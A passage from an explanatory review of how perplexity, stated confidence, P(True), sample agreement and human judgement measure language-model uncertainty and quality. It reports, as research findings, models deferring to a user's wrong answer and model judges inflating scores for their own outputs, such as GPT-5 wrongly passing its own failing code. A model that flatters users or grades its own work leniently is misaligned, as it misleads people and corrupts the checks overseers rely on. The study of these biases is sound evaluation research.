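| Agreement with 100 further responses | 0.836 | 0.125 | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.144 |

Scoring only the final answer made every average worse. The likely reason is that by the time the model writes its answer, the reasoning has already settled what the answer will be. The probability of an answer across all the reasoning the model might produce is:

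P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

The answer-token score measures how probable the answer is given the one piece of reasoning the model wrote. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a problem lead to 12 and 40% lead to 15, and the model has a 0.99 probability of writing whichever number its reasoning reached. The answer-token score is 0.99 for either answer. Agreement between attempts estimates an answer's total probability across all the reasoning the model might write, which would be about 0.6 for 12 and 0.4 for 15. The whole-response score includes uncertainty during the reasoning, but mixes it with uncertainty about wording.

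Agreement also has limits, since it takes many times more computation and a model that makes the same mistake in every attempt will still show perfect agreement. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) reports AUROC values of about 0.68 to 0.90 for agreement and ECE values of 0.09 to 0.58. In one case agreement had an AUROC of 0.79 and an ECE of 0.54, so it ranked the answers fairly well but was badly calibrated.

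Zollo and colleagues recalibrated token probabilities without an answer key. They generated two responses to each question in a calibration set and recorded only whether the final answers matched. They then fitted a rising step function from token probability to the rate of agreement, and used it to convert each new response's score into a confidence. This reduced the average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069, but AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.647. Recalibration can bring confidence closer to accuracy, but it cannot make perplexity better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The correction can also fail on new material. When they calibrated on one mathematics dataset and tested on the other, the average ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the raw probabilities.

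### Choosing among answers to one question

AUROC usually compares answers to different questions, so a score can get a high AUROC just by correlating with how hard the questions are. Choosing the best of several answers to the same question is a different test, because question difficulty is the same for all of them.

In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), Kang, Zhao and Song had Llama 3.1 8B generate 64 solutions to each problem and used several confidence scores to choose among them. On recent mathematics problems, accuracy stopped improving beyond 16 candidates when they chose by perplexity, but kept improving up to 64 when they chose by self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token distributions are from uniform. On problems with definite answers, however, choosing the solution with the highest self-certainty was less accurate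 than taking the most common answer.

One of their examples shows that a wrong solution can have lower perplexity than a correct one. The model had to solve x² − 12x + 16 = 0. One attempt incorrectly factored the left side as (x − 4)(x − 4) and concluded that x = 4. Another used the quadratic formula and correctly found 6 ± 2√5. The wrong attempt had an average perplexity score of 1.18 and the right one 1.21. Once the model had made the mistake, the steps that followed from it were easy to predict.

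Kang and colleagues also found that perplexity favoured longer responses and ones that never gave an answer, possibly because some of these responses repeated themselves and repetitive text is very predictable. A system that picks the response with the lowest perplexity should therefore at least discard those without an answer first, as Kang and colleagues did in their selection tests.

### An applied case: summarizing old code

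Businesses still run a lot of software written in COBOL, an old programming language, and much of it has no documentation. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which AI-written summaries of this code need expert review. Infosys, an IT company that employs some of the authors, has put the approach into use.

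Their method has three models summarize the same piece of code. A fourth compares the Infosys model's summary with each of the other two and scores how well they agree in meaning. The method also converts the summary's perplexity to a score from 0 to 10, with 10 for a perplexity of 1.2 or less and 0 for 8.5 or more. Agreement makes up 60% to 80% of the combined score and perplexity the rest. A model then rates how much of the code's logic the summary covers, and a low rating reduces the total. Perplexity has a limited role because, as Colombo and colleagues point out, a model can write a fluent, high-probability summary that completely misinterprets the code.

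A test of the method compared a language model's summaries of an openly available credit card program with summaries written by experts. The experts accepted 16 of the 17 summaries with high confidence scores, 6 of the 10 with medium scores and none of the 3 with low scores. All five summaries with a perplexity above 6 needed correction.

These results are encouraging but weak. The paper describes 100 pieces of code but reports results for only 30. As described, the tested score combined perplexity with coverage and left out agreement between models, the central part of the method. Yet one summary with a perplexity of 7.8 and a coverage score of 7 received a confidence of 5.5, when that formula gives about 0.7. The full formula could give 5.5 if agreement were high, so it is unclear which version was tested. The paper also reports token probabilities from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Tao and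 colleagues had to treat a later Claude model as one that did not provide them. The test therefore does not show how much perplexity adds to agreement and coverage.

### Questions without one right answer

All of these tests need some way to mark answers, and most use questions with one right answer. Goloburda and colleagues examined what happens when questions don't have one. They wrote three versions of each of 539 questions: one with a single right answer, one that accepted any of several answers (such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War), and one too vague to answer without clarification. The table gives the average PRR for three of the scores.

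| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

All 16 scores became less useful in both harder settings, but for different reasons. When a question has several right answers, a model may spread its probability among them, which makes each one seem uncertain. On vague questions, the models almost never asked for clarification. They usually picked one interpretation and answered it confidently, and their uncertainty scores were lower than on ordinary questions they got wrong. Goloburda and colleagues counted any direct answer to a vague question as an error, which is stricter than some users would be.

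The evidence is weaker still for open-ended requests. Ye and Ng (2024), in *Self-Judge*, had five models respond to instructions that included coding, writing and everyday advice, and measured quality with GPT-4's ratings. On 850 instructions, the average correlation between the perplexity-based score and the ratings was 0.12. When they added 805 instructions from another collection, it fell to 0.0008. The response's similarity to three further samples correlated with the ratings at about 0.4 on both sets. These were older models, and GPT-4's ratings covered helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy, so a low correlation does not prove that perplexity failed to detect factual errors. But the results don't support treating low perplexity as a sign of a good response.

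For many questions of advice or opinion, nobody can write an answer key, so researchers cannot calculate how often low-perplexity answers are correct. If someone asks whether to leave a job, several recommendations may be reasonable, and the best one may depend on facts the person has not mentioned. Researchers can measure whether the model would give the same recommendation again, or whether people find it helpful. A good AUROC on trivia questions does not show whether low perplexity predicts correct answers to questions like this.

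## Comparisons with stated confidence and human judgement

Researchers also measure uncertainty without using an answer's token probabilities, by asking the model how sure it is, having readers judge how sure its text sounds, or looking at how much people disagree on the same question. These methods measure different things, so their results can differ from perplexity without any of them being wrong.

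### Four other measures

The most direct way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for a number. The prompt might request a percentage after the answer, and a program then extracts "80%" from the reply. The model generates this number as text, so it partly reflects what the model has learned about how such numbers usually look. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of research on how people and models express uncertainty, that people often round to multiples of five, so even "65%" may be only a rough estimate.

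P(True) also involves a question to the model, but the program ignores the reply. It shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, P(True) is 0.75. Like perplexity, P(True) requires access to token probabilities, but it is calculated from a one-word verdict on the finished answer, so a longer answer does not add terms to an average.

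In a third approach, readers or a model acting as a judge see only the text and rate how sure the writer sounds or how likely the answer is to be right. The two ratings can differ widely. For example, "The capital of Australia is definitely Sydney" sounds certain, but a reader who knows the capital is Canberra will give it no chance of being right.

The fourth measure is the entropy of people's answers to a survey question. An even split between two options has an entropy of 0.69, and a 95–5 split has one of 0.20. Researchers check whether the model is more uncertain on questions that divide people. However, people can disagree without being unsure. Half the respondents may firmly support a policy while the other half firmly oppose it.

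### Perplexity against the model's own reports

Tao and colleagues compared perplexity with most of these measures on the same factual questions. The table shows their results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The hedging scores come from a small model that converts phrases such as "I think" into a confidence between 0 and 1. Semantic uncertainty is related to semantic entropy. The last column is the average over the three question sets.

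| Measure | AUROC, SimpleQA | AUROC, NQ-Open | AUROC, PopQA | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Stated number | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| P(True) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Hedging, ordinary prompt | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Hedging, told to hedge when unsure | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Semantic uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

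Perplexity ranked the answers about as well as stated confidence did, with the highest AUROC on two of the three sets. But it had the worst average calibration, although stated confidence was also badly calibrated.

P(True) was close to chance for this model. It did much better for the smaller Qwen3-8B on NQ-Open, where its AUROC of 0.73 matched perplexity's, so the weak result may be particular to gpt-oss-120b or to the prompt. Stated numerical confidence varied just as much between models, with an AUROC on SimpleQA of 0.84 for GPT-5 nano, 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. When Tao and colleagues told models to hedge if they were unsure, the hedges had an AUROC of 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 but only 0.53 for GPT-5. These results do not show whether someone using a new model should ask it for a number or for ordinary words.

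*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared stated confidence and P(True) with agreement between samples. In the main test, a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters answered each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions 16 times. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 for stated confidence and 0.596 for P(True). The other two measures were near certainty for most answers, right or wrong.

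Matta and colleagues also checked whether the scores behaved like probabilities. Since each question has one right answer, the model's confidence in the different answers should add up to 1. They added up its confidence in each distinct answer among the 16 samples, and the total differed from 1 by an average of 5.1 for stated confidence and 4.1 for P(True). A model that gave six different answers and was completely certain of each would be off by 5.

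Agreement passes this test automatically, because the shares of the samples always add up to 1, but it failed a test on two-step questions, such as where the director of a film was born. Giving the model the director's name makes the question easier, so its confidence should not fall, but agreement fell on 31% of such questions. The near-certain scores broke this rule much less often, though a model that is almost 100% confident in everything has little room to break it. Matta and colleagues did not test perplexity, so they leave open how it would compare with P(True) on the same answers.

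### Near-certain numbers and irrelevant wording

The case for stated confidence is mainly practical, since it works on closed models, takes only a few extra tokens and is readable by users. In principle, it could also reflect a model's uncertainty about a fact without being affected by an unusual choice of adjective.

Models' stated confidence tends to cluster near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three small reasoning models answer each question in a training set ten times. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. They also gave high confidence to wrong answers, so users cannot rely on it to pick out the right ones.

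Token probabilities vary more finely than stated confidence, and they don't require an extra question whose phrasing might affect the result. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Google's small model Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of its first next-token distribution had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions. This result is for entropy rather than perplexity, but it shows that the model's probabilities contained information missing from its stated confidence.

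The main objection to perplexity is still that it includes doubt about wording, but asking the model how confident it is does not entirely avoid this problem. Matta and colleagues found that both stated confidence and P(True) could differ sharply between two answers with the same meaning. Earlier, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the phrasing of the prompt easily affected stated confidence, and that token probabilities only partly explained that confidence.

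The evidence on calibration is also mixed. Cacioli cites 2023 work by Tian and colleagues in which the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. This fits the results for gpt-oss-120b, where stated confidence was too high but perplexity was worse.

### How sure the text sounds

To build their hedging score, Tao and colleagues had four commercial models write answers at five levels of confidence, then paid people to rate 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each. They trained a small model to predict the average rating. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when prompted to do the same.

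These errors probably make the task look easier than it is. To remove careless ratings, the researchers kept only those within one standard deviation of the mean for the sentence's intended level of confidence. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and the discarded ones must have included some honest differences of opinion. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

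Linguists and psychologists have measured the same vagueness in ordinary speech. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The meaning also depends on the subject. Listeners take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than to insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. People also hedge to be polite, especially towards someone of higher status. A hedge in a model's answer may therefore reflect patterns of polite writing more than uncertainty about the fact.

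In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions with explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. The participants estimated the chance that the model's answer was right without seeing the model's probabilities. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right.

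Readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then had the models open each explanation with words that matched their internal confidence, such as an expression of doubt when confidence was low. With these explanations, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

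The models' probabilities contained useful information that their ordinary explanations did not convey. Steyvers and colleagues used the probability of the chosen letter for multiple-choice questions and P(True) for trivia questions, not the perplexity of the explanations, so their results do not establish whether readers trust low-perplexity text more.

A judge model can replace the human readers, but its ratings may not match its own token probabilities. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a mismatch when it took both from the same model.

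### Disagreement between people

Three related studies tested whether models are more uncertain on questions that divide people. The first, *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Watson and colleagues, 2025), used 38 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. None had a right answer, so differences in factual knowledge could not explain the results. The study compared eight measures of uncertainty on small Llama and Mistral models. The entropy of the ten most likely next tokens followed human disagreement most closely, but the match was weaker in larger models.

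In *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025) repeated the test with 2,998 survey questions and ten models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Several kinds of entropy, including entropy over the answer options and over the whole vocabulary, had a correlation of at least 0.5 with human disagreement in every model. This is surprising because the models chose the most popular human answer on only 27% to 43% of questions, compared with about 26.5% for guessing.

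Neither study tested perplexity, but the second tested a closely related measure, the probability of the top token. If a model's answer is one token and the program takes the most likely one, perplexity is 1 divided by that token's probability. The top token's probability was one of the few measures without a consistent correlation with human disagreement. This suggests that the spread of probability over the other options matters, which perplexity does not measure.

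*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) directly compares perplexity with human uncertainty. The researchers tested 30 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using perplexity to score open-ended answers to 421 general knowledge questions that older adults had answered in an earlier study. Almost no model showed a significant correlation between its uncertainty and people's, whether the researchers used perplexity or averaged entropy.

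However, for the open-ended questions, this experiment compared perplexity with the average time people took to answer, not with how much they disagreed. On the multiple-choice version, entropy correlated less consistently with response time than with disagreement, so the lack of a correlation for perplexity may be partly due to the use of response time. The researchers also describe converting perplexity to uncertainty by subtracting it from 1, which is backwards because higher perplexity already means more uncertainty. This would reverse the sign of a correlation but not change its strength, so it does not explain why they found almost none.

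Even entropy's match with human disagreement varied with the questions. It was weak on a large set of opinion questions modelled on the game show *Family Feud*, and generally weaker in instruction-tuned models. The researchers also trained simple linear models to predict human disagreement from a language model's internal activity. For Gemma 2 9B, these predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the human data, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on output probabilities. This suggests that the model's internal activity contained some information about human disagreement that was hard to detect from its output.

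If perplexity or entropy matched human disagreement, it would help predict which questions are contentious. That would not make either measure a better guide to the truth, because people can agree on a false answer, and an expert can be rightly certain about a question that divides the public.

### Training better stated confidence

If the problem is that models state poor numbers despite having better information, training might help. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted a proper scoring rule for this purpose. The model answers a question and then writes a confidence from 0 to 100. The training program checks the answer and looks at the probability qᵢ that the model gave to each possible number i:

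loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

Here y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, which Li and colleagues call the tokenized Brier score.

To see why this rewards good calibration, suppose the model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. If it always states 95%, it loses 0.05² on the 70% of answers that are right and 0.95² on the rest, an average of 0.27. If it always states 70%, the average is 0.21. More generally, when the true chance of being right is η, the expected loss from stating confidence c is

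(c − η)² + η(1 − η)

The second term does not depend on c, so the best c is the number closest to η. The full loss is an average of such terms weighted by the probabilities qᵢ. Li and colleagues proved that a model minimizes it by putting all its probability on that closest number.

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained on about 2,000 HotpotQA questions with known answers, which require several steps of reasoning, and tested on that dataset and four others. For the Llama model, average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 and average AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.674. Accuracy fell slightly on most datasets.

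Li and colleagues also measured P(True) on the original Llama model. P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.669, almost the same as stated confidence after training, but its ECE was 0.343. Trained stated confidence was therefore about as good as P(True) at ranking answers, and much better calibrated. On TriviaQA, P(True) was still clearly better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.775 against 0.682.

Cacioli's experiment on Gemma 3 4B shows how such training can fail. The preregistered plan was to have the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers would set a confidence target between 5% and 95%, which the model would learn to state after its answer. To avoid training the model on false answers, the plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right.

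This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. The remaining targets were mostly 95%, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%. On new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered rules required stopping at that point.

Cacioli then ran an exploratory version without the filter. AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 for the model's entropy before training. A control with randomly shuffled targets stayed at chance, so the gain did not come merely from practice in stating numbers. But the trained model stated almost only two values, 5% and 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, so both values were about 17 or 18 points too extreme. Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 points. Cacioli describes the targets as coming from the model's own consistency, but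 calculating them required an answer key because they were based on how many samples were correct.

Wang and colleagues found a related problem in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness. ECE improved, but AUROC did not. Training provides feedback on a confidence level only when the model states it. If a model states 95% in 99 out of 100 responses, only one response provides feedback on any other level.

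To fix this, they add a training stage before reinforcement learning, with equal numbers of examples for each confidence level. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong answers, but not to imitate the reasoning that led to them. This improved calibration and ranking with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed about the same.

### When the measures disagree

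Suppose an answer has a perplexity of 1.05, equivalent to a confidence of 95%, but the model states a confidence of 60%. The model may be unsure of the fact, while there is only one natural way to phrase the answer. It may also have learned to state low confidence on certain subjects, regardless of how likely it is to be right. Or the two scales may not be comparable, in which case the gap could disappear once researchers adjust both scores to match accuracy on the same questions.

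An answer key can show which score better predicts correctness, but not which is closer to the model's "real" confidence, because nobody has an independent measurement of that. Matta and colleagues similarly point out that treating agreement between samples as the model's degree of belief assumes that its answers vary in proportion to its doubts. If agreement then breaks the rules of probability, either the model's beliefs are inconsistent or the assumption is false.

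The measures can also move in different directions during a conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) had models answer short factual questions, then sent follow-ups that asked again, agreed, or suggested a right or wrong answer. Tran tracked stated confidence, P(True) and the inverse of perplexity for each new answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy held steady or improved. The perplexity-based score often rose on the same turns, and Tran links this to how fluently the model repeats itself. After one follow-up, ECE fell for stated confidence, rose for the perplexity-based score and stayed about the same for P(True).

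P(True) hardly changed unless the user suggested a wrong answer. When the model switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. The model would probably have marked the answer it repeated as false, so the switch looks more like deference to the user than a change in the model's assessment.

Tran argues that these measures cannot all be estimates of a single underlying confidence. This is a good reason not to treat them as interchangeable, but one of them could still track such a confidence while the others vary with wording or conversation length. The measures may also be useful for different purposes. Tran cites a study by Kumaran in which stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later give its answer or abstain than at predicting whether the answer was right, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness.

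Agreement between perplexity, stated confidence and human judgement doesn't prove that a claim is true. A model that has firmly learned a falsehood could produce it with low perplexity, state 99% confidence in it, mark it as true and convince a reader who doesn't know better.

No published study appears to have tested whether people rate whole conversations with low perplexity as sounding more confident than those with high perplexity. Tran scored individual answers and did not use human raters. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes measuring ECE separately at each turn, which compares confidence with correctness but not with readers' impressions. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments rated single explanations.

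## Perplexity as a measure of quality, and its pull on model judges

Some researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of good writing as well as of a correct answer, though it is only a partial guide to good writing. Garbled sentences are hard to predict, but so is anything the reader did not already know, and a text that repeats one sentence over and over is very easy to predict. This also affects how developers test their systems, because they often use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grader may give predictable text higher scores.

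### Bland and repetitive text

The best-known demonstration comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue the openings of web documents, using several methods of picking tokens and generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each. They calculated the passages' perplexity under GPT-2 itself and counted how many ended in a loop, with the same phrase appearing at least three times.

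| Text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Ordinary sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search keeps several candidate texts at each step, so it usually finds more probable text than greedy decoding. In one example, the prompt described scientists discovering unicorns in the Andes, and the beam search continuation repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made the model assign a higher probability to the next one, which keeps such loops going.

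The human text was already far less probable than the text from beam search, so a better search for probable text would not have helped. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this is a basic property of language, because people avoid stating the obvious and so regularly write words that a reader could not have guessed. GPT-2 is small and old, so its loop rates probably don't apply to current assistants, but a larger model can still give a dull sentence a higher probability than an interesting one.

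Text with high perplexity was no better. Ordinary sampling often produced incoherent text, which Holtzman and colleagues blamed on the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together come up fairly often. If these tokens make up 2% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage has a 98% chance of including at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. Nucleus sampling avoids this by sampling only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.95. Its text had a perplexity close to that of human text and did best on a score that combined human ratings with the model's probabilities.

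This suggests aiming for a middle value instead of a low one. *Mirostat* (Varshney and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that holds perplexity near a target by adjusting the number of candidate tokens as it writes. The paper names two ways of missing the target: the "boredom trap", where perplexity keeps falling and the text repeats itself, and the "confusion trap", where perplexity keeps rising and the text becomes incoherent.

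Text can match the perplexity of human writing and still be bad. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) includes a method designed to produce such text. It picks the first tokens at random from the vocabulary, then chooses each later token to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to that of human writing.

### Creative prompts and temperature

Parupudi applies the same criticism to GPT-4o mini, a newer model. Perplexity favoured the low-temperature answer to all 99 creative prompts, which included describing the colour blue to a blind person. The Confidence Score favoured the high-temperature answer for 19.2% of them, and Parupudi concludes that the score is less biased against creative writing than perplexity is.

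The design cannot support that conclusion. Parupudi uses temperature as a stand-in for creativity, and acknowledges this as a limitation along with the use of a single model, but low-temperature text is more probable almost by construction. Nobody rated the answers, so we don't know how often the high-temperature answer was better. If it was better for 10% of the prompts, then the Confidence Score favoured it too often, at 19.2%. A coin toss would favour it half the time and would look less biased than the Confidence Score.

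Parupudi also reports that a "fluency" score never favoured the high-temperature answer. This is not independent evidence, because the score's reported averages match the negative logarithm of perplexity almost exactly, and two scores related in this way must rank every pair identically.

A second experiment used 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard prompts at a temperature of 0.5. The average perplexities were 1.058, 1.193 and 1.267, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Perplexity distinguished the three groups, but they differed in more than difficulty. One easy prompt asked for the chemical symbol for gold, which has one short answer, while a hard one asked for a compelling argument for and against the universal adoption of AI, which has many good answers. Perplexity may have risen because the model had more ways to answer well, and the experiment did not test whether answers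 with higher perplexity were worse.

Length may explain part of the Confidence Score's success on the same task. One version uses the lowest token score in an answer, and its average fell from 0.188 on easy prompts to 0.003 on medium ones. A longer answer has more chances to include a very uncertain token, so this version would tend to fall with length even if the questions were equally difficult.

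### Stories rated by people and by a model

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* provides the ratings that Parupudi's study lacks. The researchers collected 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each. 115 people and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, including originality, surprise and fluency. The raters did not know who had written each story. The researchers measured perplexity with Llama models that had written none of the stories, so the study tested predictability in general, not self-perplexity.

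Perplexity correlated negatively with all 11 of the judge model's ratings, so more predictable stories tended to score higher, even for surprise and originality. The correlations were weak for surprise and overall creativity, and moderate for originality and novelty.

Combining the two groups of stories may explain part of this. The judge gave every AI-written story a perfect score on six of the qualities, including originality and creativity. If the AI stories also had lower perplexity, as seems likely, this alone would produce a negative correlation across all 200 stories. Among the AI stories alone, the correlation with the judge's ratings was very weakly positive where the researchers could calculate it. Among the human stories it was still mostly negative, so combining the groups does not explain all of the effect.

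People also gave slightly higher ratings to more predictable stories, which complicates the idea that perplexity penalizes good writing. The strongest correlations between perplexity and human ratings were −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. The researchers suggest that readers may find unpredictable stories disjointed. This does not contradict Holtzman and colleagues, whose most predictable texts were stuck in loops. Among readable stories, a little more predictability might make reading easier.

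These correlations are too weak to make perplexity useful for choosing stories, and they may be imprecise. Each story had only about two human ratings, and most participants were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in translation. The researchers also used rank correlation, which detects steady increases or decreases. If readers prefer a middle level of perplexity, as *Mirostat* suggests, rank correlation could be near zero even though perplexity matters.

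### A model's translations and human ones

Quality is easier to judge in translation than in open-ended writing, because the original text limits what a good translation can say. Searching for probable text also works much better in translation. In *The Benefits of Being Uncertain*, Pistotti, Witbrock and colleagues (2025) used NLLB, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, to translate sentences between English and three other languages. They then used the same model to calculate the perplexity of its own translations and of professional human ones.

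| Direction | Median perplexity, model's version | Median perplexity, human version |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 1.44 | 2.67 |
| Japanese to English | 1.73 | 3.17 |
| Māori to English | 1.60 | 3.63 |
| English to Spanish | 1.45 | 3.29 |
| English to Japanese | 2.77 | 10.67 |
| English to Māori | 2.15 | 7.18 |

The model's own version had the lower median perplexity in every translation direction. Pistotti and colleagues conclude that perplexity often measures how closely a text follows the model's own style of translation, which is often literal. The researchers did not measure how literal the translations were, and some gap is expected because the model generated its versions from the same probabilities it used to score them. But the result still shows that perplexity cannot fairly compare a model's translation with a human one.

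Perplexity worked better for comparing the model's translations with each other. For translations into English, its correlation with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, was −0.30 from Spanish, −0.45 from Japanese and −0.64 from Māori, so lower perplexity went with better translations, most clearly for the language with the least training data. The signal was still noisy. In translations into Māori, the least probable tokens were often fragments of words, which can raise the perplexity of an acceptable sentence.

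Pistotti and colleagues also describe one correction that raised perplexity. NLLB had translated "illegal spirits" into Spanish as "illegal ghosts". A Llama model, given the right context, changed this to "alcoholic drinks". The COMET score rose from 0.76 to 0.92, and perplexity under NLLB rose from 1.30 to 1.43. As the researchers note, a different model wrote the second version, which could explain the increase. Oddly, they describe the example as one of the 10% of translations with the highest perplexity, but 1.30 is below the median of 1.45 for English to Spanish.

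*UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task* (2025) found a similar pattern with general-purpose language models. A model's confidence predicted translation quality well, sometimes better than measures trained on human ratings, but it was disproportionately high for the model's own translations. Perplexity can therefore help a developer find one model's weaker outputs, but using it to compare that model with other writers gives the model an unfair advantage.

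### Why judges might favour their own answers

Model judges often show self-preference: they rate their own answers more highly than the answers deserve. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) proposed that this happens because judges favour text with low perplexity, and a judge's own answers usually have low perplexity for that judge. They first published this explanation in 2024.

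The study used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. It measured self-preference as how often a judge agreed with people who preferred its answer, minus how often it agreed with people who preferred the other model's. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time when people preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Its bias of 0.52 was the highest of the eight models tested.

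The researchers next calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair, using the models whose probabilities they could obtain. Most of these judges chose the answer with lower perplexity more often, and four had a stronger preference for it than people did. The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. For most judges, an answer's chance of winning at a given difference in perplexity was about the same in both groups. If authorship itself mattered, a judge's own answers should have won more often.

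This is reasonable evidence that familiarity plays a part, but it has gaps. Wataoka and colleagues could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the most biased judge. They found that newer Llama models also favoured low perplexity, but the dataset had no human comparisons involving those models' own answers. One of the original judges, oasst-pythia-12b, does not fit the explanation well. It favoured low perplexity more than people did, and its own answers had lower perplexity on average, yet it slightly underrated them.

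### Tests of the perplexity explanation

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested the explanation on judges that check answers against a list of yes-or-no criteria. In two of their three tests, a program could check whether an answer met each criterion: IFEval, which includes instructions such as not using commas, and LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming problems. The third, HealthBench, uses medical conversations and less objective criteria, so the researchers took the majority verdict of five judges as correct.

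They calculated how often the judge wrongly passed answers on criteria they had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code failed, compared with 1.9% for code from unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. Because a strong programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot, the researchers also grouped code by how hard it was to judge, and GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in every group except the easiest.

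For nine judges with public weights, they then sorted all the answers by perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. If low perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 among answers of similar perplexity. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer, and compared the ratio for its own answers that it recognized with the ratio for those it did not.

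| Test | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own answers, recognized | Own answers, not recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On programming problems, the judges still favoured their own answers within the lowest-perplexity quarter, although the 95% confidence interval was wide (1.10 to 2.61). In the same quarter, the HealthBench ratio of 1.03 was statistically distinguishable from 1, but the effect was very small, and IFEval showed no sign of self-preference. The other three quarters provide little evidence because they contained few of the judges' own answers.

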